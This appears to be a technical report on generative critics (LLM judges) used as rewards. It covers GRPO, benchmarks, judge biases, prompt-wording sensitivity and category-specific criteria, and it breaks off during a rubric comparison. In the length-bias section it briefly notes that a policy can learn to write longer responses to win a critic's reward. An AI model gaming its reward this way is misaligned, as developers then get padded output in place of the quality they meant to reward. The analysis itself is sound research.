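# Generative Critics as Reward Signals: How Prompt Wording and Evaluation Criteria Affect Judgement Quality

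## What is a generative critic, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A generative critic is a language model that reads one or more responses to a request, writes an assessment of them and ends with a verdict, such as a choice between two responses or a mark out of ten. Developers use the verdict to pick the best of several responses, or they turn it into a reward, the number that a training algorithm tries to increase. The model trained on the reward is called the policy. If requests include images, the critic is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text. "Judge" is a broader term for any model prompted to evaluate responses, whether or not the verdicts are used for training. Judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes and found that they agreed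 more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

A critic takes its instructions in plain language, so whoever writes them can change what training rewards by editing a sentence. Whether the edit improves the verdicts seems to depend a good deal on how specific the instructions are and who wrote them.

The main alternative is a scalar reward model, which outputs a number and no text. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model that maps its last internal state to a score. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, includes a model of this kind, which scores each story by itself. Training needs pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability that A is the better response:

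P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a gap of two gives it 88%. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) on each pair, which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

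A scalar model normally can't take instructions. If it rewards the wrong thing, its owner has to collect new preference data and retrain it, whereas the owner of a critic can quickly try a new prompt. A person can also check the critic's explanation, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the verdict came from it. Some designs combine the two approaches. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes semi-scalar models with separate outputs for the score and the critique. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score.

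The simplest way to get a number from a critic is to have a program read the last line of its output. *Reward Auditor* (2025) instead uses the log-probability that the critic gives to the verdict token (the letter A, for instance), which keeps some information about the critic's confidence. Similarly, when the critic gives marks on a scale, a program can average the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a critic puts 60% of its probability on 7 and 40% on 8 for one response, and 60% on 7 and 40% on 6 for another. The most likely mark is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average beat the most likely mark in 92 of 120 comparisons.

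### The parts of a judging prompt

The judging prompt is everything the judge receives: the task, any criteria, the answer format and the responses themselves. A criterion is one named quality or requirement, and a rubric is the whole set of criteria, along with any score descriptions or weights. The best-known criteria are the six in the 2023 prompts of Zheng and colleagues: "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". The same list appears almost word for word in the rating prompt of RewardBench 2, a 2025 test set for reward models. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) uses that prompt as its baseline.

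The other extreme is the bare pairwise prompt, which contains two responses and the question of which is better, but no criteria. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM critic with this kind of prompt.

| Part | Rating prompt of RewardBench 2 | Bare pairwise prompt of LLaVA-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Impartial judge | None |
| Responses shown | One | Two, numbered |
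| Criteria | The six qualities | None |
| Reasoning | A short explanation before the mark | A separate template tells the critic to think first |
| Answer format | A number from 1 to 10, with nothing after it | The better response's number, or a statement that they are equally good |

These prompts differ in every row, so a gap in accuracy between them would be weak evidence about the effect of the criteria. An experiment on criteria has to hold the other rows fixed, and it is worth checking whether each one does.

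A judge can work pairwise, choosing between two responses, or pointwise, scoring one response on its own. Scoring sixteen responses pointwise takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between responses and may shift when the judge model changes. Which format is more accurate seems to depend on the judge. On the original RewardBench, a set of labelled response pairs, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it picked between two responses and 88.0% accurate when it scored each separately. The smaller models they tried often did better pointwise. In an in-between format, the judge sees both responses and scores each.

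In 2023, asking GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict made it better at judging maths answers. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the general prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem itself first, and 3 times when given a reference solution. The maths prompts also replaced the six qualities with just correctness and helpfulness, so the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues, working with models from 2024, found that leaving the explanation out gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. They suggest that once a model has written out one line of argument it commits to it, and the spread of its scores, which held useful information, collapses. When the judge had to name a winner rather than give scores, an explanation usually did help. Models trained to reason at length may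 well behave differently.

Prompts also contain prohibitions, such as the instruction in the 2023 pairwise prompts to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. Some designers split up the rubric. The template used in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) gives the judge one response and one criterion, with a scale from 1 to 5 and an instruction to disregard everything else.

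### Generic, category and instance-specific criteria

Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a lease in under 100 words. A judge could look for qualities one might want in any response, namely accuracy, relevance and depth. It could use criteria for summaries in general, checking that the main points are there and nothing is invented. Or it could check that this summary gives the two-month notice period, mentions the rent rise in March and stays under 100 words.

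Generic criteria are a fixed list applied to every request, like the six qualities above. They can be reused without extra work, but depth and creativity are poorly suited to judging an arithmetic problem. The usual phrasing ("factors such as") also leaves the weight of each quality up to the judge.

Category criteria are tailored to a type of task. Lail and Markham wrote one sentence for each of five RewardBench 2 categories. For mathematics, the judge should check whether the reasoning is logically valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. For safety, it should check whether the response appropriately refuses harmful requests and avoids dangerous content. Lail and Markham fixed the sentences before collecting any data so that they couldn't tune them to the results. They added each sentence to the end of the generic list rather than replacing the list, so the maths judge's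 instructions still include creativity. A method like this needs to know the category of each request. Benchmarks supply the category, but for live traffic somebody has to build a classifier to identify it.

Instance-specific criteria apply to a single request. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses a scoring template with slots for the legal question, rubrics and a reference answer, and the judge returns its reasons for deducting marks and a score from 0 to 100. A rubric of this kind can supply facts that the judge doesn't know, such as which statute applies, so the writer's competence matters far more than it does for a reminder to be accurate. If the rubric names the wrong statute, a judge that follows it will mark down the right answer.

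"Hand-written criteria" could mean a generic list that a researcher wrote in 2023, five sentences that experimenters wrote for their own study, or a lawyer's marking scheme for one question. A model can also write criteria at any of these levels of specificity. Specificity and authorship are separate choices, and studies that change both at once are hard to interpret.

### Training the critic and training the policy

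The word reward covers two arrangements, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Developers can train the critic itself. They take pairs of responses in which the better one is already labelled, have the critic judge each pair, and give it a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. LLaVA-Critic-R1 is trained this way, with a small extra reward for following the answer format.

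The usual training algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and compares their rewards. Suppose the critic judges one pair of responses four times, writing fresh reasoning each time, and only the first and fourth verdicts match the label. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Subtracting their mean of 0.5 leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5 here, to give advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. Training makes the first and fourth outputs, including their reasoning, more likely and the other two less likely. As Wu explains, the group mean serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need the separate value model that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains alongside the policy. Textbooks also call that value model a critic, but unlike the critics discussed here, it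 doesn't write assessments.

If three verdicts match and one misses, each match gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the miss gets −1.73, so a rare mistake is strongly discouraged. If all four match, or all four miss, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on the verdict, so bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict earns the same +1 as good reasoning. With two options and no ties, a critic that guesses will be right half the time.

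The other arrangement uses the critic's verdicts to train a policy. Here the group consists of several responses from the policy to one request, and the critic supplies the rewards. With pointwise judging, the rewards are the scores. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A harsher critic that gave 5, 3, 3 and 1 would produce the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes a constant shift. A critic that gave every response a 7 would produce advantages of zero, which is a real concern with coarse scales.

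In pairwise judging, a response's reward depends on the comparisons it wins. The reward can be the share of comparisons it wins against the other responses in its group, or a developer can compare each response with one fixed reference answer, which takes fewer calls to the critic.

GRPO uses differences within a group, so how well a judge ranks the group matters more than whether its scores mean anything in absolute terms. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) checks how often two judges, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4.8, favour the same candidates. Both models scored the same 800 outputs, four for each of 200 writing prompts, using an identical rubric. The paper reports that their rankings were largely consistent, though both judges could share a mistake, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The setup also combines features of the arrangements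 above, because it trains a critic to write critiques for another model to act on, but rewards that critic using a judge's score rather than a human label.

What separates the arrangements, I would put it, is the label—

 a critic in training has one to answer to, while a critic that rewards a policy usually has none, and its errors become part of what the policy learns.

### Preference accuracy and the test sets

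Researchers mostly grade judges by preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the response that the reference label marks as better. A judge that guesses scores 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-four tests, which have one right response and three wrong ones. Scores from the two formats aren't directly comparable. For example, a judge with an independent 90% chance of preferring the right response to each wrong one would pick the right one out of four only 73% of the time.

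Ties make it harder to measure a pointwise judge's accuracy. Malik and colleagues give half a point when the right response shares the top score with one other, a third when three share it and a quarter when all four do. Lail and Markham count every tie as a mistake, and when GPT-5.4 scored each response once, 20.4% of examples were ties. A judge that gave every response a 7 would get 25% under Malik and colleagues' rule and zero under Lail and Markham's.

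Four collections of preference data come up repeatedly in this field:

- RewardBench 2 holds 1,865 text prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties domain has several correct answers per question and its own scoring rule; the others are best-of-four.
- VL-RewardBench, from Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, holds 1,250 pairs of responses to questions about images, with labels that people checked: 749 on hallucination, 318 on reasoning and 183 general.
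- MM-RLHF is a training set of 120,000 human-annotated comparisons for multimodal models. Its companion test set is MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists separately; an accuracy "on MM-RLHF" usually refers to the test set.
- HelpSteer3, from Nvidia, contains human preferences between text responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests.

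A judge's benchmark score depends partly on how the examples were chosen, how the results are averaged and which prompt is used. For the general and hallucination parts of VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues kept pairs that a group of small models consistently got wrong, which helps explain why Qwen2-VL-7B, a member of that group, scored 28.3% overall, well below chance. GPT-4o got 65.4% of all the pairs right but 62.4% when each category counted equally. For generative judges on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried both a rating prompt and a prompt that asks for the best of four, then reported whichever worked better for each model, so two neighbouring judges on that leaderboard may have been tested with different prompts.

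### Position bias and length bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested it by having models judge pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for only 23.8%, mostly because Claude-v1 kept choosing the first answer. Those models are long out of date and near-identical answers are a hard test, but two remedies are still in use. One is to run the judge in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree. The other is to shuffle the order and take a majority over several runs, as Li and colleagues do with five. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that swapping the order lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on adversarial pairs by 11.1 points.

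Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer responses whatever their quality. It is more dangerous in training than position bias, because a policy can't control where its response appears but can easily learn to write more. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Newer judges also differ. In *Judging the Judges*, three models favoured expanded responses, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

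Scalar reward models also have trouble with surface features. In the style tests of *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6's accuracy fell by 1.7 points from the normal to the hard condition, while that of Skywork, a trained reward model, fell by 16.8.

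## How much does a verdict change when only the wording changes?

Suppose a developer adds "check that the claims are true" to a judging prompt, and six verdicts in a hundred change. The new criterion may not have caused all of these changes, because some verdicts might also have changed if the developer had only replaced "correct" with "accurate", or had run the old prompt a second time. The criterion's effect is only the change beyond what such rewording or rerunning would produce.

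### How often a judge repeats itself

Self-agreement is how often a judge repeats its verdict when given the same prompt again. It can be below 100% because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely output, but small numerical differences on the provider's servers can still change the result.

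Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on ten questions, but on eight others it differed from its most common verdict more than 20% of the time. If a judge picks A in 80% of runs and B in 20%, two runs will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

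These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary use, since Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality. He also shuffled the order of the responses in the trials, so position bias may explain some of the flips.

### Two wordings of one question

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), the largest test of rewording in this report, tested 25 judges on 880 items from datasets that people had already labelled. Each item came with two instructions meant to be equivalent. For example, the same statement was presented with "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO".

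Some verdicts would have differed even without the rewording, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated the same wording and subtracted:

change due to rewording = agreement across wordings − self-agreement

A negative result means that a model's marks agree less when the prompt is reworded than when the same prompt is repeated. When marking summaries for coherence, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the same mark every time the wording stayed the same, but only 66.8% of the time when it changed. The result is 0.668 − 1.000 = −0.332, so rewording alone changed about a third of its marks.

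One of the two DeepSeek V4 Flash entries agreed across wordings about as rarely, at 0.628, but its self-agreement was only 0.630, a difference of −0.002. Wording may still affect this judge, because noise can hide the effect. Suppose a rewording lowers the probability a judge assigns to a 4 from 60% to 40%, and the only other possible mark is a 3. A judge that always outputs the likelier mark switches from a 4 to a 3, so its agreement drops from 1 to 0. A judge that samples from these probabilities agrees with itself 52% of the time under the same wording and 48% across the two, a drop of only 0.04, even though the rewording changed the probabilities equally for both judges. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret any result with self-agreement below 0.90, which rules out 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

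The averages for the rest are:

| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Change due to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | −0.181 |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is true | 250 | −0.057 |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 130 | −0.045 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 250 | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a change smaller than 0.02 as unimportant in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Seven of the 25 judges came from a single vendor, and models from one vendor tend to share weaknesses. When the analysis accounts for this, only the changes for coherence and factuality clearly exceed the threshold. Rewording still seems to affect verdicts on the other two tasks, but the effect might be too small to matter.

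Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which has more values for a mark to shift between. Counting 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 to 3 as "low" shrinks the average from −0.181 to −0.074, which is still the largest of the four but only about a third larger than factuality's. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a change, because a judge whose confidence in "yes" drops from 95% to 55% still answers "yes".

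The effect of rewording varied widely between judges. On preference, it was 0.131 for Llama 4 Scout but only 0.004 for Gemma 4 31B. Among the three sizes of Qwen3 tested, larger models weren't reliably steadier. The software around the model also mattered. On coherence, Claude Haiku 4.5 had self-agreement of 0.998 through a direct connection, but 0.684 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. The measured effect of rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, for the reason given in the 60–40 example. A developer therefore has to measure the baseline in the system where the judge will run, and can't take one from a paper.

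Two further reasons for caution are that the study includes no OpenAI judges and that nobody independently checked whether its 40 pairs of instructions call for the same judgement. An automated audit did confirm that both instructions in each pair offer the same answers in the same direction. This guards against a problem in an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew. One of its templates asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant opposite things in different prompts, and a judge could answer both correctly yet appear to contradict itself.

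Yagubyan ran a much smaller test on the two OpenAI judges, with ten questions, two prompts, and 20 trials of each prompt per question. The more common verdict was the same under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 7 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges differ by only one question, and a standard 95% interval around 8 out of 10 runs from about 44% to 97%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a rewording. Without a second batch of 20 trials on the first prompt, it's hard to say how many of the majorities would have changed even with the same prompt. I'd take the result as a sign that the verdicts of OpenAI's models can also change with the prompt, but I wouldn't rely on the percentages.

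### How large an effect of criteria has to be

JudgeSense counts changed verdicts, whereas experiments on criteria mostly report accuracy. If a judge has near-perfect self-agreement and a rewording changes 4.5 of its verdicts in 100, its accuracy can change by at most 4.5 points. It changes that much only if all the new verdicts fix mistakes or all of them introduce mistakes. If half do each, accuracy stays the same.

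So a gain of one or two points from a new criterion could easily come from a lucky choice of words. Wording alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain in pairwise judging for most of the judges in JudgeSense, although it could for Llama 4 Scout. These are rough guides, since a noisy judge's accuracy can shift by more than its measured loss of agreement suggests. A better approach is to write several versions of the prompt with the criterion and several without it, and see whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread within each.

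### Stable judges and discerning judges

A judge that gives every response a 7 is perfectly stable under any wording but useless as a reward. JudgeSense measures stability without comparing verdicts to the right answer, so a judge that is consistently wrong gets a perfect stability score. In a separate accuracy check on coherence, only 6 of the 25 judges matched the human score at least 40% of the time, while always answering 4 would match it 34.8% of the time.

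Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to measure stability and discernment separately. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing, which uses exam answers to estimate a student's ability and how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the responses take the place of students and versions of the judging prompt take the place of exam questions. The model assumes that each response has a hidden quality θ, and that the chance of its getting at least mark k is

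P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of reaching mark k. The discrimination α sets how sharply that chance rises with quality around the threshold. A response one unit above the threshold has a 73% chance of reaching the mark when α is 1 and a 95% chance when α is 3. Each version of the prompt gets its own α and β, but the quality of a response is the same across versions.

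The edits were lighter than those in JudgeSense. One version introduced typos in five words, another added three line breaks, and a third replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. Choi and colleagues then calculated two measures:

- Prompt consistency, C_V, starts with the responses that received the same mark and measures how much their estimated quality varies. Averaging over the marks gives one figure per version of the prompt. C_V is the standard deviation of those figures divided by their mean, so lower is better, and Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.10.
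- Marginal reliability, ρ, is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. A value of 0.7, the usual minimum, means that 70% of the variation reflects differences between responses and 30% is measurement error.

C_V is a slightly odd measure of stability because it shows only whether the judge sorts responses equally tightly under each version, not whether it repeats its marks. If a typo raised every mark by one point, the same responses would still be grouped together and C_V would be zero, even though every mark had changed.

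The main experiment on instructions used TopicalChat, a set of conversations that people had rated for qualities such as naturalness and groundedness. Choi and colleagues replaced short instructions with detailed ones and report that consistency improved substantially while reliability improved only marginally. For GPT-4o judging engagingness, C_V fell from 0.52 to 0.16 and ρ fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Across all five qualities and the six judges other than GPT-4o-mini, the average C_V fell from 0.23 to 0.16, but ρ stayed at 0.71. However, C_V got worse in 7 of those 30 combinations, and reliability sometimes improved much more, as when GPT-4o's ρ on naturalness rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

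I think a more detailed prompt mostly clarifies what the judge should look for and does less to improve its ability to recognize it. For example, a longer definition of "natural" can keep the standard from shifting when a synonym is used, without helping the judge tell a natural reply from a stilted one. Neither measure shows whether added criteria improve accuracy.

Changing the scale improved reliability more. Moving from three marks to five brought ρ to 0.90 or above for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, and a seven-point scale gave no consistent further gain. However, JudgeSense suggests that a wider scale also lets more marks change when the wording changes. I'd usually accept some of that instability to get finer distinctions when a critic has to rank several similar responses, especially if the developer can average over a few runs.

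A judge can be highly reliable and still disagree with people. On a benchmark of generated and edited images, the VLM judges had ρ between 0.80 and 0.96, but C_V between 0.16 and 1.32, so none was acceptably consistent. Their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. They were apparently separating the images by something other than the quality that people had rated.

### Instructions that change the standard

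Some prompt edits look like rewordings but change the question. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used three versions of a pairwise prompt. The standard version asks for the better or correct option. The strict version adds that a response with any material factual or instruction-following error should lose. The evidence-first version tells the judge to check factual support and compliance internally before choosing. If a thorough answer has one wrong date and a thin answer has no mistakes, the judge can prefer the thorough one under the standard prompt but not under the strict one. A changed verdict could therefore be what the developer wanted.

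Ba and colleagues showed each pair to five judges under all three instructions and in both orders, then measured how far the probabilities of the verdicts moved. They used this movement as a warning sign and combined it with two other signals: how divided the panel was, and how far each judge's confidence departed from what the other judges' answers predicted. They don't report how accurate the verdicts were under each instruction or how many verdicts each instruction changed, so their experiment can't show which instruction is best.

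On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the panel's majority verdict was wrong 37.1% of the time. Among the half of items that the combined score rated safest, it was wrong 23.8% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the best of four simpler measures. On a second benchmark, the error rate fell from 21.0% to 16.0%, but the best simpler measure reached 17.0% and each test split had only 40 items. The results suggest that the combined score can help decide which verdicts a person should review. They don't show how much of the benefit came from varying the instructions rather than from swapping the order or using the other two signals.

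### Turning the scale upside down

Reversing the numbers on a scale is a cleaner test because it should not change the standard being applied. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* compares a rubric where 5 means excellent with one where 1 does. Subtracting the reversed mark from 6 puts both marks on the same scale, and a judge that follows the descriptions should then give the same mark under either rubric. As in JudgeSense, the baseline is the judge's agreement with itself when the prompt is repeated unchanged.

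Reversing the direction of the scoring scale lowered agreement by more than 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. In 25 of those 30, the 95% interval for the drop was also entirely above zero. GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell by 0.249 on summaries, so the reversal changed about a quarter of its marks beyond those that ordinary noise would change.

Without the self-agreement baseline, the same data could badly mislead somebody choosing a judge. On summaries, Gemma 4 31B agreed with its reversed marks 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 81.9% of the time, so the two look about equal. But Gemma's self-agreement was 97.7% and GPT-5.4's was 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4. Even this comparison may make GPT-5.4 look better than it is, because its self-agreement is below the 0.90 that Bellibatlu and colleagues require.

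Judges tended to be less affected by wording when they could check a criterion against a source. Six of the seven were least affected when checking whether a summary was consistent with its source, and most affected on coherence or relevance. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with its largest loss on consistency. The paper hypothesizes that having something to check against makes judges less sensitive to wording. The safety results fit this poorly, because judges were quite sensitive to reversal there even though the criteria were fairly explicit.

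One remedy is to score each response in both directions and average the scores. Compared with a single normal run, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations. But averaging two runs often beats a single run even when both use the same direction. When the researchers compared the mixed average with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, none of 20 combinations showed a clear advantage over both. For Gemma on RewardBench, mixing directions beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, so two reversed runs alone gave most of that gain. Likewise, if a new rubric's score averages two runs, the old prompt's score should too.

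## Do written criteria make an untrained judge more accurate?

Written criteria often make an untrained judge more accurate, but the gain varies a lot, and in some trials accuracy fell. In the experiments below, a longer generic list mostly lowered accuracy, a sentence about the type of task raised it by a few points, and criteria written for a single request raised it considerably. The experiments used different judges and tests, so this ordering is only suggestive.

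### One word against six qualities

Many judging prompts start from the six default qualities, which run from helpfulness to level of detail. In *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether listing all six works better than naming only helpfulness. Their normal prompt shows the judge two responses and asks it to consider "factors such as helpfulness". The longer version names all six. Apart from a typo, the printed prompts are otherwise identical, which makes this a cleaner test than most.

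The longer list lowered accuracy for five of the six judges. Llama 3.1 70B lost 0.9 points (from 64.8% to 63.9%), Qwen2 72B lost 3.9, Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.5, Mistral Large lost 4.9 and Llama 2 70B lost 8.1. Mixtral gained 0.3. The scoring rule makes these losses larger than they would be on ordinary pairs, because a judge passes an item only if it ranks the best response above each of several worse ones. For example, if a judge makes two independent comparisons per item and its accuracy on each falls from 82% to 79%, its pass rate falls from 67% to 62%, which is about the drop Mistral Large had.

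Zhou and colleagues suggest that the list made the task harder, or that no universal standard of helpfulness exists. The list may also have led the judges to apply different criteria from those GPT-4 used to produce the labels, without making them worse at judging. GPT-4 wrote up to five key features for each request and marked each response on how many it had. The instructions for writing those features called for clarity and conciseness, whereas the six-quality list calls for depth and detail. Human annotators agreed with the helpfulness labels only about 75% of the time, so a judge that disagrees with a label may well be right.

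All six judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may handle a long list better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the default list as a neutral starting point.

### One sentence for each category

Lail and Markham tested whether adding a sentence about the example's category to the same six qualities would make judges more accurate. The judges scored four responses to each of 1,753 RewardBench 2 examples from 1 to 10, and a judge was right only if it scored the correct response higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time with the default list and 74.7% with the added sentence. When Lail and Markham resampled the examples 2,000 times, accuracy was higher with the longer prompt in more than 99.9% of the samples, so the gain is unlikely to depend on a few lucky examples.

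| Category | Examples | GPT-5.4, default list | GPT-5.4, with sentence | Sonnet 4.6, default list | Sonnet 4.6, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 75.7% |
| Focus | 495 | 70.1% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Safety | 441 | 87.3% | 90.6% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| Mathematics | 183 | 61.2% | 73.2% | 75.3% | 68.1% |
| Precise instruction following | 159 | 34.0% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 44.5% |
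| All | 1,753 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 72.3% | 74.1% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 12.0 points in mathematics and 3.3 in safety. The changes in factuality and focus were within the noise. Accuracy in precise instruction following, where the judge checks things like format and length, fell by 1.9 points, or about three examples. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the test, so its gain adds about 1.3 points to the total. The same five sentences would have had a larger overall effect on a benchmark with more maths questions.

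Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.8 points overall, but the maths sentence seems to have hurt it. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.3% to 68.1% with one mark per response, and from 89.0% to 75.3% when Lail and Markham averaged eight marks. With 183 questions, the smaller fall could be due to chance, but the larger one is unlikely to be. Perhaps a judge told to check every step marks down correct answers with untidy derivations, although the published figures can't confirm this. Lail and Markham conclude that their gains carry over from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's. That is true of the overall scores, but a developer who tuned a maths sentence on GPT-5.4 and then moved to Sonnet could lose accuracy without noticing.

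The abstract's main result is a gain of 13.5 points, to 85.8%, but very little of it comes from criteria. The gain is measured from Sonnet, with one score per response and no category sentence, to Claude Haiku 4.5, with eight scores per response and the sentence. Haiku with eight scores and no sentence reached 84.8%, so the sentence added only one point.

### How much of the gain is tie-breaking?

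The sentence also reduced GPT-5.4's ties, which count as mistakes, from 20.4% of examples to 17.4%. That fall of three points exactly matches the gain in accuracy. Assuming these are ties for the top mark, the rest of the errors are examples where a wrong response won outright:

100 − 71.7 − 20.4 = 7.9% with the default list

100 − 74.7 − 17.4 = 7.9% with the sentence

On balance, the sentence turned ties into right answers but didn't reduce the number of outright mistakes. Individual verdicts may have moved in both directions and cancelled out.

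If the judge had broken those ties at random, at least half of them would have gone to a wrong response, and outright mistakes would have risen by at least 1.5 points. They didn't rise, so the sentence seems to have helped the judge identify which of the tied responses was better. This is still useful in policy training, where tied responses earn the same reward, because separating them correctly gives the policy something to learn from.

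The size of the gain depends on the scoring rule. Malik and colleagues' rule gives partial credit for ties. If every tie were between the right response and one other, the judge would already have received half credit for each, and the sentence would add 1.5 points instead of 3.0. Ties among more responses, or among only wrong ones, receive less credit, so the gain under that rule is probably between 1.5 and 3.0 points.

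Averaging eight marks leaves few ties. GPT-5.4's accuracy was then 81.5% with the default list and 83.6% with the sentence, while ties fell from 4.5% to 3.2%. Mistakes also fell, from 14.0% to 13.2%, so a little of the gain here came from correcting them. The sentence seems to have helped by moving the marks of better and worse responses slightly further apart, not by making the judge steadier. Repeated marks for the same response varied about as much with it as without it.

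The experiment probably overstates how much the criteria help. Lail and Markham chose each sentence using the benchmark's own category label, so no judge received the safety sentence for a maths question. A classifier on real traffic would sometimes make that error. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, leaving only the short explanation the prompt asks for. A model that reasons at length might check the steps of a proof without being told to. Finally, they tried only one wording of each sentence, so some of the three-point gain could come from lucky phrasing.

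Other additions to the prompt also helped a little. When Lail and Markham showed GPT-5.4 one graded response, accuracy rose to 72.4% even if the example came from an unrelated category, and to 73.8% if it was a poor response from the same category. Some of the benefit of a category sentence may therefore come from giving the judge more guidance of any kind.

Both researchers work for Composo AI, an evaluation company, so they have an interest in showing that judges are easy to improve. But they published their code, fixed the sentences in advance and recommend a method that anyone can copy for free. The main gap is an independent replication with differently worded sentences.

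### Rubrics against a bare question

Lail and Markham never removed the default list, so their experiment can't show what criteria add to a prompt that has none. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, began with a bare pairwise prompt containing only the request and two responses. They then added a short rubric, with a different one for each subset of the original RewardBench. The judges were three small Qwen3 models, and each saw every pair in both orders. The results for the largest, with 4 billion parameters, were:

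| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| With rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3× |
| With reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2–1.6× |
| Three samples | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0× |
| Thinking mode | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5× |

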